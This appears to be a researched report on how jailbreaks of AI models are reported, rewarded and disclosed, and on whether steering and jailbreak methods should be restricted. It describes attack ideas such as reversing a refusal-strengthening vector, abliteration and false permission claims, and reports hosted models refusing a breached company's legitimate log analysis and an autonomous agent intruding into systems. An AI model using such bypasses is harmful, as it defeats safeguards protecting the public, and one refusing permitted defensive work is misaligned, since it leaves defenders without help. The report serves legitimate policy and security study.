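OpenAI accepts reports from the public about other kinds of AI misuse through its *Safety Bug Bounty*. The programme excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that jailbreaks in general are out of scope, and that OpenAI handles certain types of harm in separate private programmes. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have discrete steps for fixing them, so a serious jailbreak with no simple fix might not qualify.

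Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to AI Frontiers. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, tried those tools for their August 2026 AI Frontiers essay. They could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but they couldn't describe the jailbreak on either form, and neither form guaranteed a response.

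SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the team a report of a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper later found newer Grok models more resistant, so the company may have acted on the report without answering it. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is working on a fix, and so can't judge when it would be safe to publish.

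Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Its summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades cover much more than reporting channels, so they are a poor guide to how easily outsiders can report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind received the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that pay for jailbreaks.

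### Objections to the confidentiality terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have criticised the current channels in the most detail, and both have a stake in changing them. Barton-Cooper has found severe jailbreaks and struggled to report them. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments, and could gain work from a system that relied more on outside specialists. Both can also describe from experience what happens after a developer receives a report. Even FAR.AI, which knows people at many of the companies, finds that developers set their own timetables and don't promise to act on a finding.

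They accept that early publication could cause serious harm, and they want agreements to keep covering full prompts and harmful outputs. They object to a publication ban that continues after the developer has fixed the problem, since by then it may protect the company's reputation more than the public. Researchers who want credit or want to warn others can either sign away the right to publish or stay out of the programme. Some then publish on social media, where attackers can use a jailbreak before anyone has fixed it.

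Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in the same essay why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme. One worked on related problems but thought the confidentiality agreement was too much to ask. A few comments aren't enough to tell how many capable testers stay away, and the companies don't publish how many applicants decline to sign.

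The rules also make it unclear whether a participant may tell a second company about a jailbreak that works on that company's models. Anthropic's biology programme, which covers jailbreaks that might help someone make a biological weapon, forbids disclosure outside the programme without consent and has no published exception for other developers. By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 policy on ordinary software flaws encourages researchers to send separate reports to every affected AI company and promises never to restrict such reports.

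Anthropic says the biology agreement is meant to protect the programme's confidentiality. Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose, since attackers could use details of the classifiers, and the test questions would be less useful if future participants could prepare for them. The published terms give no reason why participants must keep quiet about a jailbreak that no longer works. One possible reason is that a close variation might still work, but Anthropic could address that concern by allowing a general description, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

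They suspect that outside pressure explains why Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than biological ones. The timing supports this, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme just after the government had restricted Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. But the risks could also justify different rules, because a company can repair a flaw in its software that a jailbreak reveals, while nobody can repair the leak of instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous.

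Anthropic similarly defends openness about software flaws by arguing that reports of them help defenders more than attackers. The argument depends on defenders being able to fix what is reported. It would apply to a jailbreak if publication helped other developers strengthen their classifiers, but not if it only helped attackers get biological instructions from models that have no classifiers.

Another objection is that companies grade the reports themselves. Anthropic decides the size of a biology reward with an internal rubric, at its sole discretion. A company that acknowledges a severe jailbreak has to pay for it and may damage its reputation, so it has an incentive to give a low grade. An unfair grade would be hard to detect, because the participant can't show the jailbreak to an outside expert without permission. The industry's draft severity scales could help, but only if someone other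 than the developer applies them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence, a concern legal scholars raised in 2024. As evidence that companies worry about liability, the essay notes that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but later withdrew its support. However, OpenAI also runs one of the two paid programmes for jailbreaks, which creates the kind of record that a company worried about lawsuits would be expected to avoid. Some companies may not acknowledge reports because they fear lawsuits, or because their safety teams are overworked.

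Their claim that researchers outside the paid programmes have no safe way to report a biological or chemical jailbreak is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case. The company's 2025 policy invites jailbreak reports by email, and the invitation doesn't require a confidentiality agreement. However, the policy's legal protection covers research that follows its rules, which exclude adversarial testing of models. Someone who reports a jailbreak this way might therefore not know whether Anthropic's promise not to take legal action applies.

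### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A software flaw usually lies in particular lines of code. Once the company corrects them, customers can install the new version and researchers can check that the flaw is gone. But a fix for a jailbreak, such as the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 suspension, only makes the harmful response less likely.

In its draft severity scale, Anthropic allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and would take a long time to patch, which partly supports Google's argument about long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, and Anthropic did produce its new classifier in less than three weeks. Both positions could be right about different jailbreaks, but a company can find out which kind it is dealing with only if someone can report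 the method to it.

An incomplete fix makes it hard to decide when an embargo should end. A researcher who waits until the jailbreak never works may never publish, but if the embargo ends on a fixed date, the jailbreak may still work when the details come out. The parties could agree on a measurable target, such as a block rate that an outside tester confirms on variations of the original technique. They could also release a general description at the deadline and keep the working prompt private, much as Barton-Cooper did.

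Finding everyone affected is also difficult. The Log4Shell flaw endangered products from a huge number of companies, but each company could check whether its software contained the faulty code. To learn whether a jailbreak works on another model, someone has to try it, and the result may change when the developer updates the model. Some affected models are likely to be open-weight, and an embargo can't protect copies already on people's computers. But it can give the developers of those models time to improve the next version, and companies that host them time to add a classifier.

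The developer of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once, while customers may take months to install an update to most other software. Public warnings are partly meant to hurry those customers, so they are much less urgent for hosted models. A developer that can fix the problem quickly also needs only a short embargo. The remaining arguments for publication are that it lets customers compare companies, other developers test their own models, and governments see how quickly a company responded.

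Proving that a jailbreak works can itself be dangerous. Researchers can demonstrate many software flaws harmlessly, for example by opening a calculator on the target computer, but to prove that a biology jailbreak gives useful answers, they have to obtain at least some of those answers. The company then needs a secure way to receive the answers and a biologist to check their accuracy. A public email address is poorly suited to this, so some screening of participants is reasonable, even if a permanent ban on publication is not.

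### Sharing reports between companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, have an information-sharing agreement that lets them warn each other privately. In principle, a jailbreak reported to Anthropic could reach OpenAI this way without the finder breaking a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers wants the members to publish how much they use the information-sharing agreement, because outsiders can't tell how often it produces warnings.

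In July 2026, a group from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released open-source software called FLARE-AI for reporting flaws in AI systems. It sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process, so researchers can use an established coordinator instead of finding the right person at each company. The tool can't make a developer respond. Its usefulness for jailbreaks will depend on whether companies that exclude jailbreaks from their own programmes accept reports of them from CERT/CC.

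Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose several changes that companies could make immediately:

- Confidentiality agreements would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.
- Companies would publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and researchers could appeal to an independent specialist.
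- Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover a wide range of harms.
- Companies would regularly share data on jailbreaks and ways to block them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have partly met the third demand, since their biology programmes now run continuously. The companies' programmes still cover few subjects. A jailbreak for chemical weapons, for instance, falls outside the published scope of both Anthropic's biology programme and its cyber programme.

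Letting researchers inform other affected developers seems the easiest improvement. It would do the first company little harm, because the warning could stay confidential, and it could protect users of several other models. Independent appeals would be more expensive and more controversial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let a company overrule the specialist, but only with its leadership's approval, and the company would have to include each such case in published statistics. A company that often gave unfairly low grades would then risk its reputation.

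In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. A researcher would pass an identity check and submit a jailbreak once. The clearing house would rate its severity with help from outside experts, then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the problem, during which the clearing house could give them shared data for training classifiers. Afterwards, the clearing house would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a company-financed fund, and release statistics on how often each model was jailbroken and how long the fixes took.

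Those statistics could be the most valuable part of the proposal, since results from authorised tests are hard to compare. Even if the clearing house used one scale for every company, its figures would depend on which models researchers chose to attack, so a popular model might collect more reports than a less secure one that nobody tested. The time each company took to fix a confirmed jailbreak would be easier to compare, provided the clearing house accounted for how hard each jailbreak was to fix.

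A clearing house would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, which thieves could obtain in a single break-in. Notifying more organisations also raises the risk of a leak. If each of ten recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The clearing house could reduce this risk by sending the full prompt only to developers whose models had failed a test, and a general warning to the rest.

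Its independence would also need protection. If the companies paid for the rewards and helped write the severity scale, they could press for low ratings or threaten to withdraw. CNAS's proposal avoids that problem by giving the assessment to two US government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency. But foreign developers may hesitate to accept reports from a process that includes a US intelligence agency, and foreign researchers may hesitate to submit reports to it. A nonprofit coordinator might reach more of these developers and researchers, though it would have no power to make a company fix anything.

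Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that poor reporting channels carry their own security risk. They cite Anthropic's earlier warning that someone who can't report a jailbreak for fair payment may sell it on a black market. They also cite an independent researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft flaws as an example of what can happen when a company threatens researchers or breaks its commitments. Neither shows how often poor channels lead people to sell or publish jailbreaks. A clearing house could collect some of that evidence by asking people who submit reports whether they first tried to contact the developer and what happened.

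## Arguments for and against restricting the methods

Coordinated disclosure delays publication while developers try to fix a weakness. Some people want to go further and keep a method, tool or model away from certain users indefinitely. Whether that makes sense depends largely on what they want to restrict.

### Five possible restrictions

| Restriction on | Who practises or favours it | What it would prevent | Main cost |
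|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods | OpenAI and Anthropic, through the confidentiality terms of their biology bounties | Copying by people who could not work out the method themselves | Other developers can't test for the weakness |
| Releasing finished prompts or vectors | Goyal and Daumé III, and Barton-Cooper | Immediate reuse by people with little skill | Other researchers find it harder to check the results |
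| Controls on hosted models | Companies that sell access to closed models | Activation steering by customers | Customers can't add protective steering either |
| Access for unvetted users | Anthropic, for some security work | Anonymous use of the most dangerous abilities | Delay and loss of privacy for honest users |
| Releasing weights | Companies that keep their strongest models closed | Removal of safeguards by people who download the model | Less local use, outside research and competition |

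A research team can withhold a finished vector on its own, but keeping a method secret is much harder because everyone who might discover it has to cooperate.

A company that hosts a model can decide alone which controls to offer. It already denies customers access to the model's internal state, and it could also withhold token scores, which Dong and colleagues' system prompt strength method requires. It can't remove text input, because customers use it to tell the model what they want.

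The most common trick in the Talos logs is a false claim of permission. Vetting would help against it if the company checked what people are authorised to do as well as who they are. But Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that vetting applies to whole accounts and whole models. A virologist who passes may also get the model's hacking skills, and one who fails gets a weaker model for every purpose.

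Restricting weights is the most disputed option. In late September, Anthropic released a report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which argued that the model poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about open models, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia wants the United States to develop more of them. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model.

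In the same summary, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from holding most of the power. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a country that stopped its own companies from releasing weights would gain little time unless other countries did the same.

### The case for restriction

Publishing the details of a method can reduce the skill needed for misuse, as happened when research on the refusal direction led to abliteration. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that software for removing safety protections is also available. It is unclear how much misuse the research added, because people with a model's weights could already retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

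Publication is also irreversible, whereas a researcher who withholds a method can still publish it later. When nobody knows how dangerous a finding is, this favours waiting. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, because developers who don't know about the weakness go on releasing vulnerable models, which attackers may exploit in the meantime. The argument therefore supports delaying publication more than keeping a method secret permanently.

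The lack of a quick fix is a further reason for caution. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give an example from 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the system, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Anthropic, by contrast, published *Many-shot Jailbreaking* partly because the weakness was hard to fix and needed more people working on it. Publishing an unfixed weakness makes sense if the extra researchers are likely to find a remedy before attackers do much damage, but nobody can be sure of that in advance.

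### When publishing helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe set out conditions that determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have acquired the knowledge anyway or if they can't apply it. They gain most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse language models, and 50 of them could work out a certain method alone. If a paper describing the idea enables 200 of the 1,000 to use it, including those 50, the paper helps 150 people. If finished software enables 900, the software helps 850. Researchers can therefore reduce the danger considerably by withholding the software, even if they publish the idea.

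Publication helps defenders most if they didn't already know about the problem, if more people start working on it as a result, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to distribute. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because companies can write a patch within weeks and install it automatically. Nuclear engineering does not, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone protect against nuclear weapons.

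Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, for example, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. This applies less to steering, because the weakness is in the model, and the developer of a hosted model can change it. Their framework also considers only security, and a paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its scientific value.

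### Testing a steering method that works in both directions

If a paper explains how to derive a vector that strengthens refusal, readers can probably weaken refusal by reversing the vector. The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions to such a paper, to a finished vector for weakening refusal, and to a working universal jailbreak for hosted models.

| Condition | Paper on the method | Finished harmful vector | Universal jailbreak |
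|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it alone? | Skilled ones could, from earlier research | Skilled ones could | A few could, after a long search |
| Could they apply it? | Only with the weights and some skill | Only with the weights, but with little skill | Yes, with little skill |
| Would defenders learn something new? | Yes | Little beyond the paper | Yes, but a private report is enough |
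| Is there a remedy? | For honest users | Not on copies people already have | Usually a partial one |
| Can the remedy spread easily? | Yes, through steering software | No | Yes, each developer can update its own model |

The paper's greatest danger is how easily someone can turn its defensive knowledge into an attack, which Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability. In their example, an attacker who learns how a detection system works still has to find a way around it. Turning a protective vector into an attack only requires changing its sign.

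Anyone able to steer a model away from its safety training could already retrain it, so the paper mostly adds convenience. It helps defenders more, because people who steer models for harmless reasons can use it to test and repair their own steering vectors. Publishing the method therefore seems better for security than withholding it.

Publishing a finished harmful vector gives defenders little that the paper doesn't, and it lets less skilled people use the method. Withholding it makes the results slightly less convenient to check. The main defenders against a universal jailbreak are the model's developers, who can learn everything they need from a private report. These judgements would change if someone found a steering method that users of hosted models could apply, or one that got much more dangerous help from a model than retraining does.

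### Objections to restriction

The most common objection to restricting the methods is that much of the relevant knowledge is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard this when deciding whether to publish, because if every researcher reasons that others have published similar work or soon will, the whole field publishes. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for results that the field could still withhold. It fits published results less well, because researchers can't withdraw them, as with the 2024 work on the refusal direction.

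Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives a different reason why "already known" is not a complete answer. An information hazard is a risk that arises when people spread true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds, and three of them occur in research on steering:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A finished vector or jailbreak prompt is similar.
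- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. The discovery that one direction largely controls refusal would qualify.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out which known possibility is especially effective. A league table of attacks might do this.

Attackers have to search countless options for a good one, so a paper that ranks known jailbreaks can help them even if it contains nothing new. But the same ranking helps developers decide what to fix first, and clumsy secrecy can create an attention hazard by drawing notice to the information it is meant to hide. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

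Bostrom also notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise the same concern about the bounty agreements. Bostrom doesn't recommend a general policy in the article, and he says that the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge are so large.

Another objection is that nobody can ban prompting. A prompt is ordinary language, and a model that accepted no instructions would be useless. The documented misuse supports this objection. A criminal who tells a coding assistant "I own this server" did not learn this from a research paper, so limits on publication would not have prevented it. Narrower restrictions are still possible. Researchers can withhold a particular universal jailbreak so that people can't copy it, though others may write something similar. Companies can also prohibit harmful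 purposes and close the accounts of people who pursue them, whatever wording they use.

Restriction may also deprive defenders of methods they need. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and publish them more readily than other tools. This approach works if the defence is hard to turn into an attack. The single safe example that Chen and colleagues placed after the user's request is a good candidate for publication, since attackers already knew that harmful examples have the opposite effect. The approach works badly for a vector, because publishing the protective version also publishes the harmful one. The developer of a hosted model can avoid this problem by using the vector privately, but people who adapt open-weight models depend on what others publish.

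Outside researchers also find flaws that developers miss, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) told the US Copyright Office that legal fears were discouraging independent work on AI trustworthiness. They cited an open letter signed by more than 350 researchers and professionals. The signatories wanted stronger legal protection, so the letter is evidence of widespread concern but doesn't measure how many studies researchers abandoned.

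Supporters of restriction can reply that developers could give vetted researchers special access. This would preserve much of the testing and protect dangerous details better than open publication does. But it would let developers choose their own critics, unless a government agency or another independent body did the vetting. Researchers without a well-known employer might also struggle to get approval, although nothing suggests they are worse at finding jailbreaks.

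### Comparing risk with what is already available

Many disputes over restriction come down to *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to some baseline. It resembles capability gain but takes more into account, including how many people might misuse the release and how well others can defend themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied the idea to open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its procedure in six steps:

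1. Specify who might do what harm, and how.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the additional risk from releasing weights.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that additional risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In 2024, the procedure indicated a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws but a considerable one from fake intimate images made without consent. The cyber result is now out of date because models have become far better at finding and exploiting flaws. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* acknowledges that the procedure doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't by itself determine whether to release a model.

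A comparison between an open model and its alternatives at the time of release can soon become misleading. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But later retraining can weaken the model's protections, and better reasoning can make misuse more practical. The framework therefore recommends setting triggers for further evaluation and testing open models most strictly before release if they exceed the best closed ones.

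Critics object most strongly when companies use a competitor's model as the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to such comparisons. A company might lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker ones, reasoning that attackers would use the competitor's model anyway.

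For misuse, that reasoning holds only if attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because different models may be good at different parts of a task. Some attackers do switch readily, as one criminal in the Talos study did after a refusal.

Small increases in risk can also add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 10% over the last, the total would reach about 2.6 times its starting level, but comparing each release only with the one before it would show just a 10% increase each time.

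The industry association's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that fixed baselines provide consistency but could handicap development, depending on what other developers do. To limit the danger of a race to the bottom, OpenAI promised in the version of its policy that Williams and colleagues reviewed to announce any reduction in its safeguards and to stay more protective than the competitor it was responding to. If every company followed that rule, each reduction would still permit a slightly smaller one at another company.

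The same accumulation can happen with methods. Each new steering paper usually adds little, but a long series can turn a difficult experiment into software that anyone can run. The marginal comparison is useful for deciding whether to withhold one paper or vector, but a fixed baseline is better for deciding whether the total risk has become unacceptable and the field should change what it releases.

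### What safeguards cost defenders

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code.

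The team then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own computers. The work took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the log's passwords and keys inside the company. Fortune (2026) later reported that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work. The intruder turned out to be a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one.

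The refusals hampered the victim of an attack without preventing access to anything dangerous, since GLM-5.2 could do the same analysis. Hugging Face had the expertise and hardware to run a large model itself, but a smaller organisation might not have. The company didn't report how much time it lost or whether the delay let the intruder do more damage, so it is unclear how much harm the refusals did.

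People drew different conclusions from the Hugging Face incident. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business is built on open models. He said that defenders in the middle of an incident can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code. Yet the company wrote in its disclosure that the case is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test, before any attack, a model they can run themselves.

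Sacks's argument measures risk against what a competitor already offers, so it has the weaknesses of that approach. GLM-5.2's ability to analyse a log also doesn't show that it can do everything the hosted models' safeguards block. The case does support the narrower change of letting defenders examine attacks that have already happened.

That exception is hard to make safely, because a hosted model that helped anyone who claimed to be responding to a breach would be easy to deceive, as the Talos logs show. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, said that no leading provider offers genuine responders a verified way round the safeguards. That may be too sweeping, since Anthropic had announced a verification programme for security work in June. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, so such a programme helps only those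 who enrol beforehand.

### Restricting what the model knows

Vetting would be less crude if developers could give each user only the dangerous knowledge that user needs. Developers could already do this by training several models on differently filtered text, but training a leading model even once is very expensive. Roland and colleagues at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed a cheaper approach called *Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules* (GRAM), which trains one model with removable parts.

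For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons, called a module, to every layer. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general neurons and the virology module to predict the next token. Training then changes the module more often than the general neurons, so most of the virology knowledge collects in the module. The developer can delete the module from the public version and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, each either kept or deleted, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions.

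The researchers tested the method on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training text, and performance on general text barely changed. The resulting model also withstood retraining on malicious data about as well as a filtered model did. A comparison method that tried to erase the knowledge after ordinary training did much worse, because a little retraining restored most of it.

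GRAM had an advantage over filtering when half of the training text had no subject labels. With filtering, the whole model learned from the unlabelled virology text, whereas with GRAM much of what the model learned from that text still went into the virology module. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), this matters because labelling is expensive and even a small amount of mislabelled text might teach a large model something dangerous.

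Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module set larger models back further. The researchers measured the setback by how early in training an unfiltered model of the same size had predicted the text equally well. Larger models still did better on the removed subjects than smaller ones, so a larger model could remain dangerous even if deleting the module set it back further.

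Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary. The company doesn't use GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could complete a dangerous task, and nobody has worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Some dangerous abilities may also be impossible to separate from general knowledge. Cybersecurity seems difficult because someone who understands code well enough to fix a flaw often knows how to exploit it.

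If the approach works in leading models, it will reduce the need for secrecy about steering and jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can't restore a deleted module. A developer could even release weights without the sensitive modules, which would keep many of the benefits of open models while removing some of the knowledge that makes them dangerous. But as with filtering, a search tool might supply the missing knowledge, and deleting knowledge would not stop a malicious system prompt from making a model lie. Someone would still have to decide who may use the full version.

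### What the law restricts

No enacted law in the United States or Britain appears to restrict steering or jailbreaking methods in general. The closest example is Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29 and makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to a UK government policy paper.

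The offence covers programs, services and information in electronic form, so it might apply to a file that adapts an ordinary image model for this purpose. The Act also extends an existing offence concerning "paedophile manuals" to artificial images, which brings the law close to restricting instructions as well as tools. According to a UK government factsheet, ministers may permit organisations to possess the generators for testing. The Act therefore shows how a government could prohibit a harmful use and still allow safety research. A similar law for steering vectors would be harder to write, because the same vector can be useful or harmful depending on its sign.

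In the United States, a selective tracker of federal AI legislation by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one enacted law as of August 3, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, regardless of how the images were made. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a July proposal that targets models rather than methods. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models.

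Researchers worried more about an older US law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical protections on copyrighted works. Some feared that it might apply to jailbreaks and asked the Copyright Office to exempt research on AI trustworthiness. The Office refused in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Office's reason was that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201.

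The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the refusal a partial win because the US Copyright Office had also clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate Section 1201. Alger (2024) reports the same clarification in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*. The clarification removed one legal threat but gave researchers no right to test a hosted model. A company can still close researchers' accounts for breaking its terms of use, so in practice those terms restrict jailbreak research on hosted models more directly than Section 1201 does.
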